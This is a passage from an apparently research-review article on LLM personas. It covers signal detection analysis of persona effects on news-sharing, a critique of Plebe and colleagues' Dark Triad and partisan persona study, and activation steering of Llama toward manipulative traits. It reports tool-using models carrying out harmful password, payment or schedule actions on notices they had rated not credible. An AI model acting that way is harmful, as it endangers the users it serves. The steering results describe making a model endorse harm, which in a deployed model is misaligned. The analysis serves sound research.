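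Zhao and colleagues found much the same in records of models doing real agent tasks. They used the actions and language of 80 models to derive six behavioural factors, such as how planful or energetic a model was. The correlations between these factors and the models' self-reported Big Five scores averaged 0.11 in absolute value. Extraversion and "energetic", which should be closely related, had a correlation of only 0.07.

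Both comparisons undermine the use of a questionnaire as a substitute for observed behaviour, but they don't show that persona prompts fail, because the models compared were in their default character. In a study of how a persona judges news, the best check is some other behaviour that the trait should affect.

### Ratings by a second model

A second model can read a persona's replies and rate how well they fit the intended trait, which avoids relying on self-report. The work by Contreras gives this method some support, with an average correlation of 0.51 between human ratings and those of three LLM judges.

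LLM judges' ratings can still match a model's self-reports more closely than people's ratings do. For "responsiveness" (adapting to and engaging with users), self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was just significant in one uncorrected test of 25 models, so it may not hold up. If it does, a researcher who uses an LLM judge to confirm a questionnaire score could have two measures that agree with each other but not with human readers.

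*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on rating persona fidelity, which is how well a reply fits its assigned character. In one example, someone congratulates a friend on finishing a book. The reply written for a highly agreeable character thanks the friend for his selflessness and kindness, while the one written for an extravert proposes dinner and drinks. Both replies are friendly and sensible, so a judge that mainly scores conversational quality will rate both highly for agreeableness.

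Each group in the hardest test set contains one correct pairing of profile and reply and two near misses like this one. GPT-5.4, asked to consider several aspects of the reply before rating it from 1 to 5, rated the correct pairing above both near misses in 46.6% of groups. Three human annotators achieved 75% on a sample of 50 groups. The direct ratings also changed when the researchers used a different judge model, raised the temperature or replaced the five-point scale with a seven-point one.

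An alternative, PRISM, has a judge model answer three narrower questions about how the reply frames the task, how it relates to the other person, and its style. For each question, the judge chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "does not fit". The PRISM score is the average probability that the judge assigns to "fits the persona". With a Qwen2.5 model as judge, PRISM ranked the correct pairing first in 68.2% of groups.

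Part of that improvement comes from avoiding ties. With whole-number ratings, a judge often gives two replies the same score, which counts as a failure if the correct one must come strictly first. Llama 3.1's direct ratings succeeded in only 3.9% of groups, while random ordering would succeed in a third, so it must have produced many ties. When a tie counts as half a success in each pairwise comparison, GPT-5.4 scores 79.1% and PRISM with Qwen 80.9%, against 90.5% for people. For a manipulation check, averaging several ratings or using the judge's probabilities is therefore better than relying on one whole number, although neither will help a judge that can't distinguish agreeableness from extraversion.

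### Sensitivity and threshold

Once a model has taken on a trait, signal detection theory can separate the trait's effect on the model's ability to discriminate from its effect on the model's tendency to say yes. Psychologists developed the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can detect a faint tone, but it also applies to a model that accepts or rejects headlines. Accepting a headline can mean calling it true or agreeing to share it, depending on the question.

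The hit rate, $H$, is the proportion of true items that the judge accepts. The false-alarm rate, $F$, is the proportion of false items that it accepts. From these come two measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z(p)$ gives the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1.

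The formulas assume that each item gives the judge some evidence for saying yes, and that the judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The amount of evidence follows one bell curve for true items and another for false ones. True items give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. Lowering the threshold raises both $H$ and $F$ without moving the curves. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a judge who treats true and false items alike. The threshold $c$ is measured from the midpoint between the centres, so it is negative for a judge who readily says yes and positive for one who is reluctant to.

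Suppose a model decides whether to share each of 100 true and 100 false headlines, first without a persona and then as two invented characters, one eager to share and one bad at telling true headlines from false ones.

| | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Headlines shared, out of 200 | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 90 | 30 |
| Eager persona | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.77 | −0.29 | 121 | 46 |
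| Undiscerning persona | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 92 | 42 |

For the baseline, $z(0.60)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.30)$ is −0.52, so $d'$ is about 0.78. The eager persona shares 50% more false headlines than the baseline, but it also shares more true ones. Its $d'$ is practically the same, so only its threshold for sharing has changed. The undiscerning persona shares fewer false headlines than the eager one, but it has lost most of the baseline's ability to treat true and false headlines differently.

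Earlier work with other kinds of prompt would lead us to expect the eager pattern. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, studied whether models give in more often to a user who is right than to one who is wrong. When they instructed GPT-6 Luna to change an answer only if the change survived a re-check, it gave in less often to both kinds of user. Its $c$ rose by 0.82 when users claimed authority, while its $d'$ did not improve. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines the same question with prompts designed to shift a model's bias. In the 14 comparisons where acceptance rates were not stuck near 0 or 1, the threshold moved reliably every time, but $d'$ did so in only three. Personas change much more of the prompt than these instructions do, so they could have a larger effect on sensitivity, but a researcher should first rule out a change in threshold.

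### Main effects and interactions

A persona's main effect is its average effect over all items, true and false together. In the invented example, the eager persona raises the overall sharing rate from 45% to about 60%, while the undiscerning persona raises it only to 46%. A study that reported only overall sharing would show a large effect for the eager persona and almost none for the undiscerning one, whose discrimination has fallen sharply.

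A claim that a persona reduces veracity sensitivity therefore needs evidence of a persona-by-veracity interaction, meaning the persona changes the difference between true and false items. A simple test compares the gaps in acceptance rates between true and false items. The gap is 30 percentage points at baseline, 29 for the eager persona and 8 for the undiscerning persona. A significant increase for false headlines and no significant increase for true ones would not establish an interaction, because the two increases may not differ significantly from each other.

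The raw gap can mislead when acceptance rates are very high or very low. A persona that shares 97% of true headlines and 86.5% of false ones has the baseline's $d'$ of 0.78, but its raw gap is only 10.5 points. An analysis of raw percentages would find an interaction even though only the threshold had moved. A probit regression avoids this by working with $z$ values:

$$z(P(\text{yes})) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + \beta_2 P + \beta_3\,(P \times V).$$

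Here $V$ is ½ for true items and −½ for false ones, and $P$ is 1 with the persona and 0 without. With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the baseline $d'$, $\beta_2$ is the change in $c$ with its sign reversed, and $\beta_3$ is the change in $d'$. For the eager persona, $\beta_2$ is 0.42 and $\beta_3$ is about zero. For the undiscerning persona, $\beta_2$ is 0.03 and $\beta_3$ is −0.58.

Repeating the same headlines many times doesn't make up for having few of them. Fifty runs on each of 40 headlines produce 2,000 answers, but the result may still depend on a handful of unusual stories. To account for this problem when they estimate uncertainty, Basta and colleagues draw whole questions at random, each with all its conversations, and the same method suits headlines.

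### Where the formulas break down

The value of $z$ is infinite at 0 and 1, so a judge that accepts every true item has no finite $d'$. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. The corrected result depends on the number of items in the test. Accepting 20 true items out of 20 gives a corrected hit rate of 0.976 and a $z$ of 1.98, whereas accepting 200 out of 200 gives a rate of 0.998 and a $z$ of 2.81.

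A saturated hit rate also makes comparisons of $d'$ less informative. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models had to tell words they had produced from words they had been given. All of them recognised their own words perfectly, so the differences in $d'$ came entirely from false alarms. The problem was worse for Basta and colleagues, who could not reliably estimate $d'$ or $c$ for Llama 3.3 70B because it gave in to users in 96 to 100% of conversations, whether the users were right or wrong. A persona experiment would have the same problem if it used headlines that everyone recognises as true or false.

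The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption by measuring how confident three small models (Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 3 8B) were in their own answers to factual questions. The curve for correct answers was wider than the one for wrong answers in all 42 conditions. Judging headlines is a different task, but equal widths can't be assumed there either.

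When the evidence distributions for true and false items have unequal widths, a change in threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. Suppose the evidence has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for false items, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for true items. With the threshold at 0.5, the formula gives a $d'$ of 0.83. Moving the threshold to −0.5 reduces $d'$ to 0.50, although the evidence is unchanged.

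Ratings avoid this problem. A reposting scale from 1 to 5 has four possible cut-offs between no and yes, and each gives a pair of values for $H$ and $F$. The area under the curve plotted from these pairs (AUC) is the probability that a random true item gets a higher rating than a random false one, with ties counting as half. The AUC requires no assumption about bell curves, but it can change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. As Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC increased by 0.07 to 0.15 while the models answered fewer questions correctly. The persona and the baseline therefore have to be tested at the same temperature.

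### Believing a claim and sharing it

The same formulas apply to "Is this true?" and "Would you share this?", but the results can differ because people sometimes share claims they know to be false. A persona that shares true and false claims at nearly equal rates has a low $d'$ for sharing, but it might still tell them apart well when asked whether they are true.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models without personas often acted against their own judgement. They wrote 196 false notices, some asking for passwords or payments and others giving wrong schedules or locations, and paired each with a legitimate one. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it with simulated tools. Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out the harmful action in 27% of the cases where it had rated a false notice 3 or lower, and Qwen3-14B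 did so in 99%.

Removing the rating made harmful actions 15 percentage points more common on average. An experiment that asks about accuracy and then about sharing in the same conversation may therefore make the persona look more careful than it would otherwise be.

A warning about misinformation cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut correct actions on legitimate notices from 89% to 48%. If harmful actions count as false alarms and correct actions as hits, the formulas give a $d'$ of 1.78 before the warning and 1.43 after it, while $c$ moves from −0.34 to 0.76. With this number of notices, the drop in $d'$ could be due to chance, but the change in threshold is large and means that Gemini became more reluctant to act on notices of either kind. Yet Kanaan and colleagues report that the same warning made the models' credibility ratings better at separating legitimate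 notices from false ones, so better judgement did not lead to more selective action.

Simulated people can have the opposite problem. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) gave models the profiles of participants in three online surveys and had them predict each person's answers about misinformation. The models' predictions linked sharing to belief more closely than the participants' own answers did. The contrast with the tool-using models may come from the task, since a user's request pushes an assistant to act and a simulated respondent has no such request. Either way, a model's answers about belief can't be used to measure what it would do, or the reverse.

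To separate belief from sharing, an experiment should ask about each in its own conversation, with and without the persona. If $d'$, which measures how well the answers separate true claims from false ones, falls for sharing but not for accuracy, the persona can still tell the claims apart but gives truth less weight when deciding what to share. If $d'$ falls for both, the persona's judgements of truth have changed too, though the model's own judgements may not have changed if the prompt asked it to forecast the persona's answers.

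## The news-sharing experiment with Dark Triad and partisan personas

Plebe and colleagues published their experiment in May 2026. They had models predict whether a user would share a news item but did not ask them whether the item was true, so the results don't measure belief.

People find a claim more credible when a photograph accompanies it. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, react the same way. They also varied the models' personas, but analysed their effect less thoroughly.

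### Headlines, models and ratings

PolitiFact's journalists rate claims on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Plebe and colleagues worked backwards from 1 July 2025 to collect 250 claims rated true or mostly true and 250 rated false or pants on fire, leaving out the two ratings in between. Most of the claims date from after mid-2024, so they are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Each item combines the claim, its source and date, the opening paragraphs of PolitiFact's article, and the article's main picture.

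Those opening paragraphs may reveal whether an item is true. GPT-4o removed articles that stated a verdict, but some of the remaining ones still contain hints. One false item is Donald Trump's claim that a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. The accompanying text calls Trump "keen to boast about his crowd sizes" and mentions the campaign signs visible in the crowd, so a model could doubt the claim from the journalist's wording alone. The researchers also note that false items were often more emotional or controversial than true ones. A persona that shares more true items than false ones may therefore be responding to style as much as to accuracy.

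The four models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, and two open models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-1.6 and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL. Each model was tested under 25 conditions. Eight were personality profiles, one for each Big Five and Dark Triad trait, and one was the no-persona baseline. The other 16 were demographic profiles, one for each combination of sex, age, race and party, with two values for each attribute. Under every condition, the model rated all 500 items with and without the picture, ten times each, at a temperature of 0.9, for a total of a million answers across the four models.

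The model had to identify the item's message and supporting arguments, consider whether they fitted the user's personality and knowledge of the world, and then give a rating from 1 to 5. Because the instructions required the model to consider the profile, some effect of the persona is built into the task.

Plebe and colleagues then reduced each rating to a yes or a no. They counted a 4 or 5 as yes and a 1 or 2 as no, and split the 3s evenly between the two. If ten answers about a headline include four ratings of 4 or 5, two 3s and four ratings of 1 or 2, its sharing rate is 0.5. This method removes some differences in how models use the scale. GPT-4o-mini tended to choose "strongly agree" when it shared an item and plain "disagree" when it did not, while Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite. But the method also discards the separate cut-offs that would have let them calculate an AUC for each persona.

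Some of the four models' results deserve more weight than others. Fleiss' kappa measures how closely the ten answers to the same prompt agree, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was between 0.55 and 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. LLaVA-1.6 scored only about 0.25 and often gave several ratings when the prompt asked for one. Qwen2-VL reached 0.87 on true items with pictures, but mostly because it chose "strongly agree" so often. It also seldom followed the instruction to reason step by step.

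### The effect of pictures

Adding the picture raised sharing by 14.5% for false news and 5.3% for true news. These are relative increases, and models shared false items less often without pictures, so the same rise in percentage points gives a larger relative increase for false news. For example, when GPT-4o-mini predicted for Black users, pictures raised its sharing of false items from 28.1% to 34.1% and of true items from 57.0% to 59.7%. The relative increases were 21% for false news and 5% for true news, but sharing rose by only 6.0 and 2.7 percentage points.

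Plebe and colleagues tested this difference with a regression that included an interaction between pictures and veracity. Across all models, pictures raised the sharing rate by about 2.5 percentage points more for false items than for true ones. The interaction was significant in every model except Claude 3 Haiku. In GPT-4o-mini, a blank image had no detectable effect, so the content of the pictures seems to matter. The researchers report no equivalent test for personas.

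### Sharing under each personality profile

The coefficients below compare each profile with the same model's no-persona baseline. Positive values mean more sharing.

| Profile | All models | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.417 | 0.553 | 0.364 | 0.313 | 0.579 |
| Narcissism | 0.328 | 0.440 | 0.171 | 0.266 | 0.607 |
| Extraversion | 0.267 | 0.190 | 0.164 | 0.364 | 0.599 |
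| Openness | 0.166 | 0.202 | −0.028 | 0.209 | 0.494 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.120 | 0.279 | −0.027 | 0.178 | 0.108 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.010 | 0.001 | −0.209 | 0.113 | 0.197 |
| Agreeableness | −0.032 | −0.087 | −0.215 | −0.029 | 0.380 |
| Neuroticism | −0.263 | −0.217 | −0.515 | −0.369 | 0.205 |

It is not entirely clear what these numbers are. Plebe and colleagues define each one as the Pearson correlation between a model's sharing rates with the profile and its sharing rates without it, but they also say that a positive value means the profile increased sharing. Both statements can't be right, because a correlation shows whether the two sets of rates rise and fall together across headlines, not whether one is higher overall. If a profile raised or lowered the sharing rate of every headline by 20 percentage points, the correlation with the baseline would be exactly 1 in either case.

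The researchers probably correlated the sharing rate with the presence of the profile, coded as 1 or 0, which would give the sign the meaning they assign to it. A smaller, earlier version of the study supports this reading. *I'll believe it when I see it* (Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports a coefficient of 0.016 for the user's sex on text-only items. Under the stated formula, a model's ratings for male users would be almost unrelated to its ratings of the same headlines for female users, which is implausible. If the coefficient describes a difference between two groups, it means that sex made almost no difference.

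On this reading, squaring a coefficient gives the share of the variation in sharing associated with the profile. For all models combined, that share is about 17% for psychopathy, 11% for narcissism, 7% for extraversion and 1.4% for Machiavellianism. It is also about 7% for neuroticism, but the association is in the opposite direction.

The effects differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. Machiavellianism had no significant effect in GPT-4o-mini, which responded most to neuroticism. In Qwen2-VL, extraversion raised sharing more than psychopathy did. LLaVA-1.6 shared more under all eight profiles, including the anxious and the conscientious ones. Adding any description, regardless of its content, may have made that model more likely to answer yes.

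### Darkness, boldness or a lower threshold

Plebe and colleagues conclude that Dark Triad traits consistently increase sharing. That fits psychopathy and narcissism, which increased it in all four models. But this doesn't show that the models were responding to the callousness and manipulation that make those traits dark.

If they were, Machiavellianism should have had a large effect, since manipulation is its defining feature. Its effect was smaller than those of extraversion and openness, neither of which is antisocial. The agreeable profile should also have clearly reduced sharing, because all three dark traits go with low agreeableness, but its overall effect was close to zero.

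Boldness fits the order of the profiles better. The psychopathy profile begins by describing the user as "bold and fearless". The narcissist enjoys being the centre of attention, the extravert is the life of the party, and the openness profile also uses the word "fearless". All four profiles raised sharing overall. The neurotic user, who often feels overwhelmed or anxious, shared less. The Machiavellian user calculates every move, which gives them a reason to hold back.

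The models' written explanations are consistent with this. GPT-4o-mini's explanation for predicting a rating of 5 for JD Vance's claim about the 2020 election was that a bold and fearless user would respond to Vance's assertiveness. Boldness was also part of Claude 3 Haiku's explanation for predicting that the psychopathic user would share a false claim about election bribery in Wisconsin, but so were the user's coldness and indifference to consequences. These are only a few examples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating.

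Claude 3 Haiku's results are the best evidence that the dark traits themselves have an effect. The three dark profiles have its three largest positive coefficients, and the coefficient for Machiavellianism (0.279) is larger than the one for extraversion (0.190). Boldness and callousness probably each explain part of the psychopathy effect, in proportions that differ between models. Testing a profile of a bold, kind person and one of a timid, callous person would help to separate the two. Each profile would need several wordings, because the experiment used only one description per trait and the researchers report no manipulation check.

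Whichever part of the profile is responsible, it may have changed only how readily the model shares news, leaving its sensitivity to veracity unchanged. Plebe and colleagues write that narcissistic and psychopathic profiles increased sharing "irrespective of veracity", and that neurotic profiles reduced sharing of both true and false items. A change in willingness to share would produce this pattern on its own. The abstract accurately reports the increase for false news but leaves out the increase for true news, which makes the dark personas sound less discerning than they were in the experiment.

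Elsewhere the researchers say that the increase was greatest for false news, but a change of threshold alone could produce this pattern. If a baseline model shares 65% of true items and 35% of false ones, and a psychopathy profile raises these rates to 80% and 53%, false news gains 18 points and true news 15, yet $d'$ is 0.77 in both cases. High baseline rates can also make the increase larger for false news. With pictures, Qwen2-VL shared about 90% of true items on average across the personas, which left them much less room to rise than false ones.

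The paper shows the sharing rates for true and false items under each trait only in plots, so readers cannot calculate $d'$ for the personality profiles. A lower threshold for sharing is the simplest explanation for the pattern the researchers describe. To show that sensitivity also changed, they would need to add a persona-by-veracity interaction to their regression.

### Republican and Democratic personas

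Plebe and colleagues conclude that a Republican profile reduces a model's sensitivity to whether news is true. They report that Democratic profiles shared true news more often than false news, while Republican profiles shared the two at similar rates. Some groups, such as white Republican men, shared false news more often than true news.

This conclusion also rests on plots, which combine all four models, because the researchers report no test of whether the gap between true and false items differs by party. They tested each factor, including party and veracity, in a separate one-way analysis of variance.

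The paper does report the main effect of party, measured by $\eta^2$, the share of the total variation in sharing rates that goes with a factor. Across all models, $\eta^2$ was 0.002 for party and 0.124 for whether the news was true. If sharing rates have a standard deviation of about 0.4, as many in the paper do, these figures mean an average difference of roughly 4 percentage points between the parties and 28 points between true and false news.

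Party had its largest effect in Claude 3 Haiku, where $\eta^2$ was 0.024, or about 12 points on the same rough conversion. In GPT-4o-mini $\eta^2$ was 0.001, and in LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL the effect was not significant. Claude 3 Haiku was also the model least affected by pictures, and Plebe and colleagues warn that resistance to one influence doesn't imply resistance to the other.

Statistical significance means little for effects this small, because the 16 demographic profiles, 500 items and two formats give 16,000 sharing rates per model, enough to make an $\eta^2$ of 0.001 highly significant. The 2025 version, which used 200 items and only the most extreme ratings, found larger party effects. Its squared coefficients are about 0.017 for items with pictures and 0.013 for text alone, several times the figure in the final study. Both versions used the same models, so the effect of party seems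 to depend considerably on which headlines the researchers choose.

But a small main effect can hide a change in sensitivity, so it doesn't disprove the researchers' claim either. The paper does not report the Republican and Democratic personas' sharing rates for true and for false news in each model, which would settle the matter.

### Whether the false headlines favoured one party

Even a significant interaction between party and veracity would be hard to interpret, because people like to share news that flatters their own side. If most of the false headlines favored Republicans, a Republican persona would share more of them without being worse at telling true from false.

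Suppose that 70% of the false headlines and 40% of the true ones favour Republicans. Two invented personas, one from each party, follow the same rule. Of the headlines that favour their own party, they share 70% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones. Of the other headlines, they share 50% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. Each persona's sharing rate is therefore 25 percentage points higher for true headlines than for false ones, whichever party the headlines favour.

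Over the whole collection, however, the Republican persona shares 58% of true headlines and 39% of false ones, a gap of 19 points. The Democratic persona shares 62% and 31%, a gap of 31 points. The Republican persona looks much less discerning, although the two differ by only 2 points in how much they share overall. Party loyalty alone can therefore reproduce the experiment's pattern, in which the Republican persona's sharing differs less between true and false headlines and party has a tiny main effect.

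Plebe and colleagues do not report how many of their false items favoured each party, but they acknowledge that coverage of the Trump administration dominates the dataset and that fact-checkers' choices may have biased it. Other counts suggest the imbalance could be large.

The figures that best match the dataset's period come from *'Nonpartisan'??*, in which the conservative website NewsBusters accuses PolitiFact of bias. It counts PolitiFact's ratings of politicians from January to May 2025, which is only part of that period. Republicans received 58 ratings on the false side of the scale and six of true or mostly true, while Democrats received nine and eight. By this count, Republicans made 87% of the claims on the false side but only 43% of those on the true side. The count includes "mostly false" ratings, which Plebe and colleagues excluded, and omits claims from anonymous social media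 posts.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. The odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88% higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5% lower. Many of those mentions were attacks. When the researchers combined the mentions with words expressing contempt, anger or disgust, false statements on average slightly favoured the Republicans and true ones slightly favoured the Democrats. Both averages were very close to zero, and counting words is a crude way to judge which party a statement helps.

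The findings in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) need not contradict this. The study counted how often PolitiFact checked each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021 and found that Republicans were no more likely to be checked than Democrats. Prominence mattered far more, with 20% of members receiving 90% of the checks. But the study didn't examine the verdicts, and equal attention to both parties can still produce a collection of false claims that comes mostly from one of them. The sample also excludes presidents, and Trump is among the people PolitiFact checks most.

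PolitiFact rejects the charge of bias and says that it checks inaccurate statements, not parties. Who is right doesn't matter for the persona experiment, because the false headlines would favour Republicans whether PolitiFact singled out the party unfairly or Republicans made more false claims in those months. In both cases, party loyalty would look like a loss of discernment.

In one published answer, Claude 3 Haiku predicted whether an older white Republican woman would share a true claim that Black-owned small businesses had grown quickly under President Biden. It answered 2, partly because a Republican might be sceptical of good economic news credited to a Democratic administration. This answer lowers the Republican sharing rate for true news, but it was based partly on which party the news favoured.

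The released dataset lists the source of each claim, so researchers could label every headline by the party it helps and compare true with false headlines within each group. If Republican personas still showed a smaller gap between true and false headlines than Democratic personas did, both for headlines that favoured their own party and for those that favoured the other, party loyalty could no longer explain the result.

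### Veracity sensitivity in the race results

The paper gives separate sharing rates for true and false news by race, but not by party. The rates by race come from an additional analysis in which Plebe and colleagues added Hispanic profiles for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Treating the sharing rate for true news as the hit rate and the rate for false news as the false-alarm rate gives an approximate $d'$ for each group.

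| Model and profile | True items shared, text only | False items shared, text only | $d'$, text only | $d'$, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Black | 57.0% | 28.1% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Hispanic | 57.5% | 33.0% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini, White | 56.2% | 38.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Black | 56.5% | 25.9% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Hispanic | 60.3% | 34.0% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
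| Claude 3 Haiku, White | 57.1% | 38.9% | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On text alone, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity ($d'$) is 0.76 for Black users and about two-fifths lower, at 0.44, for white users. The two groups share true news at almost the same rate, so nearly all of the difference comes from how often they share false news. The threshold $c$ is also lower for white users, at 0.06 compared with 0.20, but this difference is smaller than the one in sensitivity. Claude 3 Haiku shows much the same pattern.

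The main effect of race does not show this. Its $\eta^2$ was 0.005 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.006 in Claude 3 Haiku. Averaged over true and false items, GPT-4o-mini's sharing rate on text alone is 42.6% for Black users and 47.6% for white ones, a difference of only 5 points. But the gap between sharing rates for true and false news shrinks from 28.9 points to 17.3. This is a milder form of the undiscerning persona in the signal detection example, and the same could be happening with party.

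Plebe and colleagues consider the differences between racial groups weak because they are small relative to the effects of veracity and pictures, and far smaller than the standard deviations. The comparison with pictures doesn't hold for false news. GPT-4o-mini shares false items without pictures 10.8 points more often for white users than for Black users, while adding a picture raises sharing of false news by 6 to 8 points, depending on the group. In Claude 3 Haiku, the racial difference is 13 points and pictures add at most 7.

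The standard deviations, which range from 0.28 to 0.44, mostly describe how much sharing rates vary from one headline to another, so they are not a good reason to dismiss the differences either. The standard error of an average over 250 headlines is about one-sixteenth as large. In a rough calculation that treats only the headlines as independent, GPT-4o-mini's difference in $d'$ is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

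These values of $d'$ are approximate because they come from rates pooled over many headlines and several profiles, and pooling tends to blur the distinction between true and false items. An exact analysis would fit the interaction to the individual answers. The rates also can't show why the groups differ. The models may associate white users with the politics that the false headlines favour. If so, the lower $d'$ would again reflect loyalty rather than a weaker grasp of the facts.

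### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Plebe and colleagues accept that the absolute sharing rates can't be validated, because nobody knows how often a psychopath or a Republican should be expected to share a given headline. They propose measuring the personality traits of real people and linking them to what those people share. They also acknowledge that they used one prompting method and one kind of news, American politics, and that their results apply to specific versions of models that change quickly.

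The researchers argue that even if their prompt inflated sharing overall, the differences between personas would remain, because every persona received the same framing. This assumes that the framing affected all personas equally. In preliminary tests, however, answers under antisocial profiles depended heavily on whether the model spoke for itself or predicted a user's response, while answers under other profiles changed little. Some of the difference between the dark profiles and the baseline may therefore come from the framing. The argument is more convincing for the comparison between Democratic and Republican users, since neither description is antisocial.

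The researchers also varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Agreement between repeated answers declined smoothly as the temperature rose, with no sudden change near 0.9, the value they used in the experiment. But they tested only one profile, a Black Democratic woman, and measured only consistency, so this test can't show whether psychopathy or party would have the same effects at a lower temperature.

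### Separating fact-checking from the persona

Plebe and colleagues recommend that news organisations build systems that keep fact-checking separate from persona conditioning. One component would judge a claim without any information about the user. Another would use the user's profile to choose topics, tone or order, but could not change the verdict.

The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers found a change in predicted sharing, but they never had a persona check a fact, so they have not shown that a profile makes a model worse at judging facts. If a dark profile mainly lowers the threshold for sharing, a separate fact-checker will make no difference unless its verdict can stop a post. The persona could receive a correct warning and share the item anyway, much as the tool-using models tested by Kanaan and colleagues acted on notices they had themselves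 rated as not credible.

If its verdict is binding, a fact-checker that makes mistakes will also block true news. But this would affect all users equally, whatever their personality or party, which is presumably what a news service wants.

Plebe and colleagues also advise stricter verification for posts with pictures, and regular audits that use both images and text. These audits should record how often each persona shares true and false items, and which party each item favours. A news service could then tell whether a persona has become worse at separating true items from false ones, more likely to share items in general, or more likely to share those that favour its own party.

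## Dark Triad traits in moral and social decisions

Dark profiles made models share more news, but the experiment couldn't show whether they also made the models worse at telling true news from false. Similarly, a model that endorses more harm in moral dilemmas under a dark persona may have stopped distinguishing justified harm from pointless harm, or may still distinguish them and accept more of both.

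Researchers have given models dark traits through persona prompts, steering and fine-tuning on questionnaire answers. Two studies from 2026, which share an author, appear to conflict on whether the resulting models lie.

### Steering with features from dark and prosocial answers

In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B using features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool researchers used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. To choose the features, they gave the model 140 statements from four Dark Triad questionnaires. It answered each in two or three sentences, once as a manipulative, entitled person and once as a kind, honest one. They then looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. Bare replies such as "I strongly agree" gave no useful contrast. They selected three features, labelled "manipulation and control",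 "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences".

For comparison, the researchers also searched the feature labels for words such as "narcissistic" and "Machiavellian", and found three entirely different features. A language model writes these labels from the texts that activate each feature, so a label may not describe how the feature affects the output.

The steered model took a 36-item empathy questionnaire, the SD3 and a new test of 12 everyday situations, such as deciding whether to claim credit for a team's work. It also rated harmful actions in ten moral scenarios, each in two versions. In one version, the harm achieves too little for any moral theory to support it, as when researchers test cosmetics on animals. In the other, utilitarians could support the harm, as when animal tests could lead to a cure for AIDS.

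| Condition | Everyday situations (1–5) | SD3 (1–5) | Harm endorsed, no justification | Harm endorsed, utilitarian case | Callousness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% | 1.77 |
| Contrast features, weight 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% | 2.53 |
| Contrast features, weight 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% | 3.73 |
| Contrast features, weight −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% | 2.10 |
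| Keyword features, weight 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Machiavellian persona prompt | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% | 5.00 |

At weight 0.4, the contrast features made the model much more likely to report a colleague's error for its own advantage and to take credit for others' work. Its score for caring about others fell from 5.00 to 4.00, while its score for recognising their emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. Similarly, people with dark traits tend to understand other people's feelings without sharing them. The persona prompt had a more extreme effect, with scores of 1.83 for caring and 4.27 for recognising emotions.

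Berg and Lulla conclude that the keyword features changed the model's self-report but not its behaviour, because they raised the SD3 score and left responses to the everyday situations unchanged. The moral scenarios don't fit this conclusion, because the keyword features raised harm endorsement there about as much as the contrast features did. A negative weight, which should have made the model kinder, also raised harm endorsement, from 20% to 40% where the harm had no justification. Some of the change in the moral scenarios may therefore be an effect of disturbing the activations in any way.

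The "behaviour" measured is also close to self-report, because the model rates, on a scale of 1 to 5, its likely response to a described situation. The system prompt describes the task as a personality questionnaire.

### Why an effect size above 10 says little about magnitude

Berg and Lulla report an effect size of 10.62 for the everyday situations. This is Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

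$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}.$$

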